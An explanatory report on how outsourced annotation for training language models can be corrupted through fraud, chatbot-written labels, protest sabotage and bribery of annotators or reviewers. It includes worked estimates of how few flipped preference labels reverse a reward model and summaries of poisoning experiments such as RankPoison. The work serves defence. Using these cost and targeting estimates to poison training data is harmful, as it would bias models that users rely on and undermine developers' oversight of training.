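# Corrupted data labelling: how outsourced annotation can be subverted and how to protect it

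## How labelling work is organised and who can change a label

Data labelling means attaching human judgements to data so that a machine-learning system can learn from them. A person marks a photograph as containing a pedestrian, a forum post as hateful, or one chatbot answer as better than another, and a developer trains a model to reproduce such judgements. Annotators, the people paid to label, rate, rank or write this data, seldom work for the developer. A company or platform called a labelling supplier usually recruits them and sells their work.

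Labels can be wrong because of haste or unclear instructions, or because someone corrupted them on purpose. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns, and it can be done through annotation without any hacking. Anyone who bribes, pressures, impersonates or angers annotators may be able to alter the labels. The harm they could do depends on how the labels are used in training and on how many other people can see or correct them first.

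### Kinds of labelling work

Classifying items is the most familiar kind of labelling work. Annotators filter hate speech, tag text or sort videos and images, all of which *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes as typical outsourced data work. Their labels train classifiers, such as content filters or the vision system of a self-driving car.

Other annotators write example answers for supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a language model learns to imitate good responses to a set of prompts. The annotator controls every word of these answers, so a single corrupted item can contain a false fact or a planted phrase.

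Ranking requires less writing but more judgement. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The two answers and the mark form a preference pair. A reward model is trained on these pairs to predict which answers people would prefer.

Expert tasks, such as a legal memo or a financial analysis, are hard to judge by a quick comparison, so specialists write scoring criteria, usually called a rubric. A rubric for a legal memo might require it to cite the governing statute and not invent cases. A grader, often another AI model, scores answers against the rubric, so one bad line in it can affect every answer graded. The scores become training rewards or test results. The news outlet Bianet describes brokers, including Mercor, Surge and Outlier, that supply coders, lawyers and bankers to write difficult prompts and grade a model's reasoning.

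Annotators sometimes write the prompts too, as Meta had them do for its Llama 2 model, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025). This makes it easier to insert a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present in the input, because an annotator who writes prompts can include the cue instead of waiting for it to turn up, as one who only chooses between answers must.

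### How a preference pair trains a model

A reward model gives each answer a number, its reward r. The usual assumption, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, ties those numbers to human choices through the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. If answer A's reward is higher by 1, its probability is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, its probability is 0.95. Training then uses maximum likelihood, which means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it takes the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the answer the annotator chose, and it adjusts the reward model to raise the sum of these logarithms over all pairs.

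Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to produce answers that the finished reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

The formula contains no term for who supplied a label or why. Suppose annotators choose A over B in nine out of ten similar pairs. A's fitted lead is then the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If someone flips one label in ten at random, A's share falls to 82% and its lead to about 1.5, so A still wins. The preference reverses only when more than half the labels on such pairs favour B. False labels scattered across a whole dataset therefore weaken the preferences the model learns, but the same number concentrated on one narrow subject can reverse a preference.

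A false label also has a larger effect on training than a true one when the reward model already strongly favours the correct answer. The size of the gradient on the reward gap is one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. If A is the correct answer and its reward is 3 higher than B's, a label for A produces a gradient of about 0.05, and a label for B produces one of about 0.95.

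### The suppliers

Developers buy labels from a market that outsiders can only partly see. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published in March 2026 by the Dutch research centre SOMO (the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations), maps this market using media reports, trade union statements and company publications. It identifies at least 30 intermediaries that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Those counts add up to 48, so some suppliers must serve more than one of these companies. Appen, one of the largest, works for all of the five except Google, according to the same map (Dias, 2026, *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*). A problem at one supplier could therefore affect more than one developer's data.

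Thirty is a minimum, since Silva calls the map likely incomplete because it relies entirely on public information. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which human annotation services they used, and the business database Crunchbase lists almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling. The map also covers data work of every kind, so a buyer cannot use it to find out which firm ranks answers for which model. Headcounts are also uncertain. The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, and adds that the true number is not public. Developers' own technical reports fill few of these gaps. Meta's account of Llama 2 describes tests of grammar, reading and judgement for its annotators, but *Decoding Alignment* found no annotator count in it and could not establish whether the people who labelled the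 preference data took those tests.

Suppliers come in two broad types. Outsourcing firms such as Sama employ or contract their workers, while crowdwork platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk pay individuals by the task. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes general marketplaces like Mechanical Turk, which also offer other work such as translation, from platforms dedicated to labelling, such as Surge AI or Scale AI's Remotasks.

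Where annotators work matters as much for security as their contract does. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) is an interview and observation study of two annotation companies. The one in Buenos Aires had about 200 data workers in one office, on fixed shifts, and forbade them to take equipment home. The one in Sofia relied on around 60 freelancers who mostly worked remotely, some on their own laptops. Supervisors could therefore see who was at the keyboard in Buenos Aires, but generally not in Sofia.

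### One label, from developer to training run

The developer is the first to influence the labels, through decisions that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) groups under annotator selection, instructions, validation and aggregation. These decisions all alter labels without anyone editing one directly. The paper finds that existing projects make them in strikingly different ways, often without giving full reasons.

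*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents the chip maker NVIDIA's labelling choices in unusual detail. NVIDIA took prompts from collections of real chatbot conversations, had 17 language models write answers, and gave annotators a ranked list of criteria. Helpfulness came first, then correctness, then clarity, and length could only break ties. If the list had put brevity first, the same honest annotators would have returned different labels. Anyone who can edit the instructions can therefore influence every label written after the edit.

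Annotators may notice such an edit but have no power to stop it. Android Authority reported that when instructions changed for people rating Google's Gemini on prompts outside their expertise, some of them raised concerns in internal chats. A Google spokesperson replied that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help when taken in aggregate. If a developer uses ratings only to measure a model, a bad rating misleads the people making decisions about the model but does not change the model itself.

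The supplier recruits the annotators, trains them on the developer's instructions and can normally read everything they see. Its training can also affect the labels. In the NVIDIA project, Scale AI managed the annotators for general, science and coding tasks, and a firm called Translated managed those for other languages. Scale's annotators mostly expressed strong preferences, while Translated's tended to give ratings close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale trained people, explicitly or implicitly, to judge more strongly, though they acknowledge that the multilingual prompts may just have been easier.

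Read access to labelling data is commercially sensitive even when nobody tampers with the data. After Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Google cut ties with the supplier, reportedly to keep Meta from seeing Google's priorities and data, according to Silva. Scale says it remains independent.

Suppliers often work through other companies. GlobalLogic, which provides raters to Google, later hired some of them through third-party contractors, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which relays reporting by Wired. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies. Each extra contract adds managers who may assign work, coach annotators or hold their accounts, and the developer may not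 know these managers exist.

Developers and annotators often do not know who the other is. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that Kenyan annotators on Remotasks did not know it belonged to Scale AI. Dias found that projects commonly use a nickname instead of the client's name and bind workers to secrecy. This gives the developer a little protection, since a briber cannot easily tell who is labelling for which model. But Dias reached the workers by contacting them directly and joining the groups where they trade advice, and an attacker could do the same. The secrecy also means that an annotator who spots something wrong may not know which developer to warn.

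The annotator reads the prompt and both answers and writes the label. In the NVIDIA project, annotators rated their preference on a six-step scale or judged that neither answer was valid, and wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. They could search the web but not use language models. They could also flag and skip a task, for example if the prompt asked for unsafe content, and so keep an item out of the data without giving a false preference.

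Who could change a label unnoticed depends on whose software records it. A worker at Sama's Nairobi office told Arends that staff there did Meta's tasks entirely in Meta's own tools, while Sama ran only the time tracking. *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026) describes similar control over the outsourcing firm Cognizant in content moderation. When the work happens in the developer's tools, the developer can keep its own provenance record, a log of who produced, reviewed or changed each label and when. If it happens in the supplier's software, the developer receives a file and has to trust the supplier's account of how the labels were made.

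Reviewers then confirm or correct what annotators wrote. The Buenos Aires company split its staff into "creators" and "reviewers", with team leaders, tech leaders and project managers above them. Corrections mostly go from senior to junior staff. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* describes managers passing on the client's interpretation of the data in team meetings, and *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) found that annotators rarely questioned how managers and clients influenced their understanding of the data. Annotators would therefore probably do little to challenge a corrupt or mistaken reviewer. Review inside the supplier also does not protect the client against the supplier itself. In NVIDIA's earlier project, *HelpSteer* (2023), Scale AI put every annotation through at least two human reviews, but the only check from outside Scale AI was the one NVIDIA did afterwards.

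When several people label the same item, the rule for merging their answers affects how much influence each person has over the final label. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair and kept the three that agreed most. They dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. They also deleted any pair that a single annotator had marked as having no valid answer. One annotator could therefore remove any pair they labelled, but could seldom reverse its result. If three of five annotators coordinated their answers, the rule would keep their labels and discard the two honest ones as outliers.

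The merged file goes to the developer's engineers, who can filter it, give some labels more weight, or change labels before training. Annotators know what the original labels were but cannot see the final ones, so they would not report a change made at this stage.

### An example project

An invented project with illustrative figures makes these differences in reach easier to compare. A developer orders 100,000 preference pairs, and 200 annotators label 500 each. Every pair receives one label, so there is no second label to merge or compare with it. The workforce is about the same size as that of the first *HelpSteer*, in which about 200 annotators in the United States produced 37,120 finished samples. The later NVIDIA project spread 40,476 pairs over more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, which reduces how much any one person can affect but increases the number of people to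 vet.

One annotator in the example project controls 0.5% of the labels. A reviewer who checks twenty annotators can overrule 10% of the labels, and whoever writes the instructions or holds the final file can affect all of them.

Suppose that 1,000 of the pairs concern one company's product, and that honest annotators would prefer the more critical answer in 900 of them. By the reward model formula, reversing that preference takes just over 400 false labels, or 0.4% of the project, provided the reward model treats these pairs as alike and learns nothing about them from the other pairs. This is less than one annotator's quota, so a person who could pick out the right pairs might manage the reversal alone on projects where annotators claim tasks from a shared pool, as a worker described to Bianet. Under random assignment, each annotator sees only about five of the 1,000 pairs, and the reversal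 takes roughly ninety people acting together. Someone who can edit the finished file can also make the reversal alone.

### Five sources of a bad label

In one pair from the project, a user asks for the safe dose of a common painkiller. Answer A gives the right figure, answer B gives a wrong one more confidently, and the label favours B. Any of five events could have produced this label, and the record would look the same in each case.

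The annotator may have made an honest error because they read too quickly or did not know enough to catch it. These errors occur mostly on hard items, and other competent annotators will usually label the same item correctly.

Annotators can also disagree without either making an error. If both doses had been correct, one careful person could have preferred the fuller answer and another the shorter one. Each label would then accurately record one person's view, and deleting it would remove information about what people want. Merging rules do not easily separate this kind of disagreement from error. Wang and colleagues, for example, dropped pairs with wide disagreement, reasoning that either the task was too subjective or annotators had missed something important.

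Low effort means doing the task without really judging the content. Dias describes Brazilian workers who classified posts for Meta through Appen, with a target of 40 posts an hour, and turned to ChatGPT for the answers. These labels can look better than honest ones because workers who consult the same chatbot tend to agree with one another.

Fraud for pay is deception about who is working or how much work they do. One person may run several accounts that appear to belong to different people, known as Sybil accounts, or pass a qualification test and then hand the account to someone else. The fraudster does not care which label an item receives, but has a strong incentive to do well on any item that looks like a check.

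Deliberate saboteurs set out to corrupt the labels themselves. An aggrieved annotator may simply want to spoil the product, and random answers are enough for that. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants to change the model in one particular way and leave everything else alone. A bribed annotator is a saboteur rather than a fraudster, because the person paying cares which answer wins. Targeted poisoning is the hardest of the five to detect from ordinary quality figures. An annotator in the example project who falsifies only the five product pairs and labels the other 495 correctly scores 99%. An honest colleague who errs on one pair in ten scores 90%, so a supplier that dismisses its least accurate annotators would dismiss the honest one first.

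## Who corrupts labels: the cases on record

Buyers of labels cannot guard equally against every way the labels might go wrong, and they can seldom tell from a false label why someone gave it. Evidence about motives comes mostly from leaked internal documents, lawsuits and annotators who talked to reporters. This evidence is too patchy to show how often each kind of corruption happens, but it shows which kinds people have carried out, what access they had and sometimes what they earned.

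This section sorts threats into three grades by the evidence for them. A threat is documented if participants or a supplier's own records describe it in labelling work. It is documented only in similar work if it happened among outsourced staff doing a different job under comparable conditions. It is hypothetical if neither kind of evidence exists, though it can still be serious.

### Fraud for pay

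Most of the evidence concerns people who fake work to get paid. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) relays what Inc. magazine found in internal documents about Bulba Experts, a programme in which Scale AI supplied training data for Google's AI systems. Scale was supposed to staff the programme with specialists, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors filled it with what the documents called spam: gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", meaning reasoning written by a chatbot.

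The spammers came through Scale's platforms Remotasks and Outlier. Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid because it had become almost impossible to catch them all. Some whom Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. A former manager who reviewed and approved work at Remotasks said that clients required contributors to have certain degrees, but nobody checked. The team that assigned contributors once sent this manager's group 800 spammers, who spammed all of its tasks.

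A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards" to remove spam before anything went to customers. Both accounts could be true, since Scale could have paid for a lot of spam and still filtered most of it out. Landymore could only speculate about how much reached Google's models. The documents are therefore good evidence of fraud inside a supplier, but they don't show that any particular model was damaged.

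Some spam is also much easier to filter than the rest. Any reviewer can spot gibberish, but one who does not know the subject will miss incorrect information, some of which may be honest error. Chatbot reasoning reads well and may be right, so a reviewer has little to object to except its origin. A supplier could truthfully report that it removes spam and still deliver a lot of incorrect information and chatbot reasoning.

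Scale's countermeasures were crude. Memos and guidelines told staff to reject or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, which would have shut out honest annotators there without stopping spammers who used a VPN. Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT's writing. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider found public Scale spreadsheets that marked some contractors as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned". A supplier's count of the cheats it has removed can therefore include people who did not cheat, and it leaves out those it never caught.

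### Annotators who hand the work to a chatbot

Workers were passing off chatbot output as their own before the current generation of models. In 2023 researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise texts and found signs of ChatGPT in about a third of the summaries, as Scientific American reported. They examined only 46 responses, so even if their detection was perfect and each response was independent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly a half. Chatbots are also especially good at summarising, so the figure does not carry over to annotators who rank answers.

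*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said this happened "all the time" and that using AI was almost the only thing that would get someone removed immediately. Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

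Two of Cox's contractors worked for Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. Mercor's reply and the contractors' accounts both indicate that the practice exists and that companies punish it, but they do not show how common it is. Some projects had more than 10,000 contractors, according to one internal document, and the contractor who said "tons" of people were caught in a group of thousands gave no number.

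In June 2026, HuffPost Greece reported on New Scientist interviews with annotators who had used chatbots against the rules. One, under the pseudonym "Alice", said that every company she had worked for clearly banned chatbots and tried to catch offenders, but that she doubted they could stop the practice. She said an annotator only has to tell the chatbot to avoid its usual style, and only the most careless get caught. She felt no guilt and blamed companies that want good data but offer low pay and short, insecure contracts.

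"Bob" used a chatbot on training tasks and was then promoted to a job catching others who did the same. According to English passages from the article, reposted by a forum user named Infrapink, his platform was Outlier, one of the two that supplied the Bulba contractors. Software took screenshots of workers' desktops at random moments, and Bob checked them for chatbots in other browser tabs or folder names that revealed chatbot use. He said that management wavered between mild tolerance and an outright ban. These screenshots would miss a chatbot on a second device, so they probably catch the same careless minority that Alice described.

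"Carol" was terrified of losing her income, so she began asking a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines. After that, it was easier to put everything through it. She now uses one model to invent a scenario for a task and another to create the files that go with it. She was trying to be accurate when she started, and it would be hard to write a rule that cleanly separates that first use from what followed. A buyer who plans only for cynical spammers will overlook annotators like her, who care about quality but submit work partly produced by a machine.

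Some people worry that chatbot labels could cause model collapse, a severe loss of ability in models that learn from other models' output. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that this was the worst case and probably was not happening in practice, since even 10% human data can prevent it. But chatbot labels could distort what a model learns about particular preferences long before it lost any general ability.

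Suppose honest annotators in the example project prefer answer A to answer B in 60% of pairs of a certain kind, and 60 of the 200 annotators do not judge at all. If those 60 click at random, A still wins 57% of the labels. If they all consult the same chatbot and it always prefers B, perhaps because B is longer, A's share falls to 42% and the reward model learns the opposite of what people prefer. This reversal would happen if more than one in six annotators used the chatbot. If honest annotators favoured A 90% of the time, it would take more than four in nine, so the danger is greatest where honest annotators are closely divided. Real chatbots are less consistent than this, and annotators may use different ones, which would reduce the effect.

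Some annotators also keep more than one account. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes labellers who learn in private WhatsApp groups how to use AI for their tasks, disguise their location through proxy servers, and maintain several accounts in case a platform suspends one. It presents this as a way of coping with uncertain work. These Sybil accounts matter to a buyer because two labels that seem to come from different people may come from the same person, in which case the second is not an independent check on the first.

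### Protest

Cox's fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, had a different motive. They said they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. They had felt guilty about this kind of work at first. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the contractor at greater length. They said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse", but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating results too.

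The claim rests on one anonymous person's account of their own conduct. Cox does not name the companies whose models this person tried to spoil, so nothing ties the sabotage to OpenAI, and nobody has compared the confession with the labels. Still, it is enough to show that an annotator can have this motive and act on it. The contractor's complaint was about the work itself, so better pay might not have changed their mind. Anger at an employer, for instance over retaliation against people who organise, could lead someone with no objection to AI to do the same.

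The contractor's doubt is justified when sabotage is scattered over a whole dataset. Suppose honest annotators choose A over the alternative 90% of the time. If one of the 200 annotators in the example project reverses all their honest judgements, A's share drops to 89.6% and its lead in the reward model falls from about 2.20 to 2.15. Random clicking by the same person would have an even smaller effect.

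This dilution depends on other people judging similar items, and sometimes too few do. Suppose only four of the annotators read a particular language and they share its pairs equally. One saboteur among them would cut A's share to 70% and its lead to about 0.85, and two would erase the preference. Experts who label a narrow subject have the same influence. A small specialist team may therefore need closer checks than a large general one, even though its members are better qualified.

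Crude sabotage is easy to detect if anyone looks for it. On pairs with an unmistakable answer, an annotator who clicks at random is right about half the time, and one who deliberately reverses the labels is almost never right. Someone who sabotages only now and then, as this contractor described, would score between a constant saboteur and an honest annotator and could pass for careless.

Group protest would be more dangerous, and annotators already have places to organise it. Cox's contractors use Slack channels to ask each other for advice, and no employer controls the WhatsApp groups. In these accounts, people swap tips about finding and keeping work, but nobody agrees to give false labels, so group sabotage remains hypothetical.

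### Bribery by outsiders

The best evidence of bribery comes from customer support, where outsourced staff, like annotators, work remotely in another company's systems. In May 2025 Coinbase (2025), the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, told securities regulators that attackers appeared to have paid several contractors or employees outside the country to collect customer data, which support staff needed to access for their jobs. The attackers then demanded money not to publish it.

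Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, report that the attackers demanded $20 million in bitcoin, which Coinbase refused to pay. The attackers took the data of more than 69,000 customers, and criminals used it to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade people to hand over their cryptocurrency. Coinbase estimated that the breach would cost it $180 million to $400 million. TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing firm, provided support staff for Coinbase from a centre in Indore, India. A source familiar with the firm's wages said its workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month.

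Lawyers for customers suing TaskUs allege that the attackers paid bribes of $200, roughly 30% to 40% of a month's wages, for each photograph of a customer's account (Weiss, 2025, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*). One employee allegedly took as many as 200 photographs on some days and had data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone. CryptoNewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named* reports that the lawyers estimate the total paid as at least $500,000. At $200 each, that would pay for only 2,500 photographs. Either the estimate is far too low, or one photograph often showed several customers, or the attackers did not pay for everything they received.

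The parties dispute how far the bribery spread. The plaintiffs allege that two employees recruited colleagues from September 2024 to January 2025, and cite a former employee who said team leaders and operations managers took part. TaskUs calls the allegations meritless and says it found only two employees who stole customer data, though it also dismissed 226 staff in Indore in January 2025. The plaintiffs say it dismissed them because it could not work out who was involved. TaskUs maintains that criminals recruited the two as part of a wider campaign that also affected other companies serving Coinbase. If this is right, dividing work among several suppliers protects a buyer less than it seems to, because an attacker can approach staff at all of them.

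The attackers were probably not a state or an established crime syndicate. A person who claimed to be one of them told Weiss and Roberts that the attackers belonged to a loose network of teenagers and people in their twenties known as "the Comm". One team bribed the support staff and passed the data to others who specialised in deceiving customers. Members of the network often want attention or mischief as well as money. People with such motives might also corrupt a famous chatbot for fun, so a developer should not assume that only a commercial rival or a government would try.

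Like the support agents in the Coinbase case, annotators often earn little by the standards of the company they ultimately serve, work for an intermediary, need legitimate access to do their jobs and can recruit one another. But a bribed label would be a worse purchase than a stolen record. Criminals can use a customer's details immediately, whereas a false label is useful only if it survives review and merging and then changes the finished model. The briber would find out whether it had worked months later, if at all. Project nicknames would also make the right annotators harder to find.

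Bribery would be harder to detect in labelling, however. Months before the extortion email arrived, Coinbase's monitoring had caught staff opening customer data without a business need. A bribed annotator would open only the items assigned to them and mark the wrong answers, so an access log would show nothing unusual.

Coinbase dismissed the staff it caught, but concluded only after the email that the incidents were all part of one campaign. A labelling supplier that dismisses annotators one by one for carelessness could just as easily fail to notice that several of them had been paid by the same party to make the same mistakes.

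### What a bribery scheme would need

In the example project, reversing the preference on the 1,000 product pairs took just over 400 false labels. At the alleged Coinbase rate of $200 each, those labels would cost roughly $80,000, which a company with a product to promote could easily afford.

Recruiting people in secret would be harder. Under random assignment the scheme needs roughly ninety annotators, nearly half the workforce, each earning about $900. If, for illustration, everyone who received an offer had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of the ninety did so would be about 1%. Some people would refuse, so the attacker would have to approach more than ninety, and the chance would be lower still.

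Bribing reviewers would be much easier. Each reviewer can overrule the labels of twenty annotators, which cover about 100 of the product pairs, 90 of them with labels worth reversing. Five of the ten reviewers would be enough, and on the same assumption there is a 77% chance that none of the five reports the offer. For a labelling buyer, the allegation about team leaders at TaskUs, if true, is therefore the most relevant detail of the Coinbase case. Checks on annotators do little to stop corrupt reviewers, who can change labels that the annotators got right.

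The assumption of independence may make the defence look stronger than it is. Colleagues who recruit people they trust would choose those least likely to report them, and if the plaintiffs are right, the Indore scheme ran for about four months. Random assignment still helps because it increases the number of people an attacker must trust, but a buyer should not rely on someone reporting a scheme.

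### Threats, states and targeted labels

A government could also coerce annotators who live in its country by putting pressure on them or their relatives, and suppliers recruit in many countries. It could instead place a willing person in a supplier's workforce or help to set up a supplier of its own. The accounts from Inc., 404 Media and New Scientist describe no annotator who was bribed, threatened or recruited to plant particular labels, and the Coinbase attackers used bribes to take data, not to alter it. On this evidence, targeted corruption by outsiders is hypothetical, although its first step, bribing outsourced staff, is documented in similar work.

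We can infer little about how often it happens from its absence in those accounts. The Inc. documents concerned spam, and the reporters who spoke to annotators were mostly asking about chatbots. None of the cases was discovered by inspecting finished labels. Contractors talked, documents leaked, and the Coinbase attackers revealed the full campaign themselves because they wanted a ransom. Someone who had paid for labels to make a chatbot recommend a product would want to keep it secret, and users who followed the recommendation would have no theft to report.

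The lack of reports is weak evidence against very large schemes. Annotators evidently do talk to reporters, even about their own misconduct, and a plot with dozens of participants would include many people who could expose it. The lack of reports is almost no evidence against a plot involving one reviewer or one engineer with access to the final file.

Attackers can also mislead honest annotators through the item itself, for example by padding an answer with convincing but invented evidence.

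### Which threats to plan for

Buyers should assume that some annotators use chatbots or run several accounts, because people have described both as routine. Except in small specialist teams, a lone saboteur requires little extra planning, since checks that catch careless work also catch most crude sabotage. Spending on protection against bribery should depend on how much someone would gain from a changed answer. Bribery deserves little attention in a grammar project but a lot in one that ranks answers about products, medicines or elections. In those projects, the first safeguards should cover reviewers and others who can alter many labels at once.

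None of the accounts includes the labels, so the last column of the table below is inferred from what each act would do to the data.

| Threat | Access needed | Evidence | Likely sign in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator submits nonsense or invented content for pay | One account | Documented at Scale AI, according to Landymore; Scale says it removed spam before delivery | Very fast work, meaningless text, scores near chance on clear items |
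| Annotator lets a chatbot do the work | One account and any chatbot | Documented by Cox and HuffPost Greece; extent unknown | Unusually close agreement between strangers, stock phrasing, a shared bias such as a taste for longer answers |
| One person works through several accounts | Several accounts | Documented as a practice in *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* | Accounts with matching hours, wording and mistakes |
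| Lone protester chooses random or worst answers | One account | Documented by one anonymous contractor in Cox | Scores at or below chance on clear items, possibly only on some days |
| Group of annotators agrees to give false labels | Many accounts and a private channel | Hypothetical | Quality drops for many people at once, or labels on one subject shift together |
| Outsider bribes annotators | Contact with workers on the right project, and money | Documented only in similar work, in the Coinbase case | Good scores overall, with one-sided errors on a single subject |
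| Outsider bribes reviewers or team leaders | Contact with a few supervisors | Alleged in similar work, according to Weiss; TaskUs disputes it | Corrections that repeatedly favour the same side on one subject |
| Criminals or a state threaten or recruit annotators | Power over workers or their families, or a place in the workforce | Hypothetical | The same as for bribery |
| Insider edits the instructions or the merged file | Administrator or engineering access | Hypothetical | A sudden shift after an edit, or final labels that differ from the provenance record |

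## How much harm a small share of bad labels can do

A buyer who knows which threats to plan for still has to estimate how many labels someone could corrupt and how much that would change the model's behaviour. Researchers describe the size of an attack by its poison rate, the share of training items the attacker has corrupted. Most published experiments use rates between 0.1% and 5%, with results ranging from no visible effect to a model that praises a chosen brand in almost every answer. Much of this variation depends on how freely the attacker could choose or write the corrupted items. Annotators usually label whatever the supplier sends them, so a buyer who relies on a percentage from a paper may badly misjudge the harm an annotator could do.

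### Random errors and consistent errors

If one annotator in the example project clicks at random through all 500 pairs, the longer answer wins about half of them. The gap between its wins and losses is typically only about 20 labels, because most errors in one direction offset errors in the other. An annotator who always picks the longer answer produces a gap of 500. The gap from random clicking grows with the square root of the number of labels, while the gap from always picking the longer answer grows in proportion to it. Ten random clickers would produce a gap of about 70 labels, and ten annotators who always chose the longer answer would produce a gap of 5,000.

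Random labelling errors only partly cancel out. When honest annotators nearly always choose the accurate answer, almost every error favours the inaccurate one, which weakens the model's preference for accuracy.

The effect of bad labels on a model doesn't depend on the annotator's intent, so a team that misreads an instruction can change a model more than a saboteur who clicks at random.

One person's labels are a small part of the project, even if they all favour the same kind of answer. If honest annotators do not care about length, one annotator's 500 labels for the longer answer raise its share of all the labels from 50% to 50.25%, and its lead in the reward model's scores to 0.01. Ten such annotators would raise the share to 52.5% and the lead to 0.10. But a small lead can have a larger effect during RLHF, which trains the language model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

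### The pull of one reversed label

Under the reward model formula, a wrong label on a clear-cut pair has a much larger effect on training than a right one, because the model already predicts the right label. When the model scores the correct answer 3 points higher, the gradient weight is 0.953 for a wrong label and 0.047 for a right one, a ratio of about 20. The ratio is always e to the power of the score lead, so it is 2.7 at a lead of 1 and 1 at a lead of 0.

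Training settles at the lead where the pull from wrong labels balances the pull from right ones. At a lead of 3, one wrong label balances about twenty right ones, so if one label in every 21 similar pairs is wrong, the lead stops near 3, even if honest annotators would have been unanimous.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) covers training on a fixed set of preference pairs collected in advance. It proves that in a simple class of models, flipping a label shifts the gradient by the same amount whatever lead the model currently gives the preferred answer. A saboteur therefore does not do 20 times more damage by flipping clear-cut pairs. With the weights above, a flip at a lead of 3 removes an upward pull of 0.047 and adds a downward pull of 0.953, a total change of 1. At a lead of 0 it removes 0.5 and adds 0.5, which is also 1. The size of the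 shift depends instead on how much the two answers differ in the features the model uses, such as length or tone.

The result is exact for reward models that compute a weighted sum of features, and for the corresponding simple form of DPO. In a general neural network, the shift also depends on the state of training, but the gradient weights are still a useful guide to which labels have a large effect at a given moment.

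The effect of a flipped label also depends on how contested the pair is. Take 100 similar pairs in which A wins 95. Flipping one label cuts A's lead in log-odds from 2.94 to 2.75. If A wins only 50, a flip moves the lead only from 0 to −0.04, but that one flip is enough to make B the preferred answer, whereas reversing the preference in the first case takes 46. A saboteur can therefore make the model less sure of something obvious most efficiently by flipping clear-cut pairs, and can change which answer wins most easily on subjects where honest people disagree.

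### Experiments that flip existing labels

Researchers began publishing experiments on poisoned preference data in 2023, using models that are now several generations old. In the experiments that most closely resemble real annotation work, the attacker can change labels but not prompts or answers.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to make a chatbot more verbose without making it less safe. Commercial services often charge by length, so longer answers cost users and providers money. The team flipped 5% of the labels marking which answer was less harmful in a public dataset of 330,000 preference pairs. Their selection method, RankPoison, had access to the whole dataset and picked flips that would affect length a lot and safety little. They then ran full RLHF on LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

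The poisoned model's answers averaged 86 tokens (words or parts of words), against 63 for the clean model, and were longer on 73.1% of prompts. The reward model had changed much less. It scored the longer of two answers higher in 50.2% of test pairs, up from 41.5%, and its accuracy on safety fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%. A developer who checked only that accuracy would probably have dismissed the drop as noise. As a side effect of the attack, the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%.

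The comparison attack is closer to what annotators could do. It also flipped 5% of the labels, but chose at random among pairs where the longer answer had lost. The model's answers were longer on 57.1% of prompts, and the share of harmful answers almost doubled to 13.7%. Random selection therefore achieved less of the attacker's aim than RankPoison and did more visible damage. With only 1% of labels flipped, RankPoison no longer did better than random selection.

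The same 5% could also change the model's style. In a separate test, the bad labels favoured answers with exclamation marks, and the frequency of these marks in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. Few honest annotators would have had a strong view on exclamation marks, so the other labels did little to offset the change.

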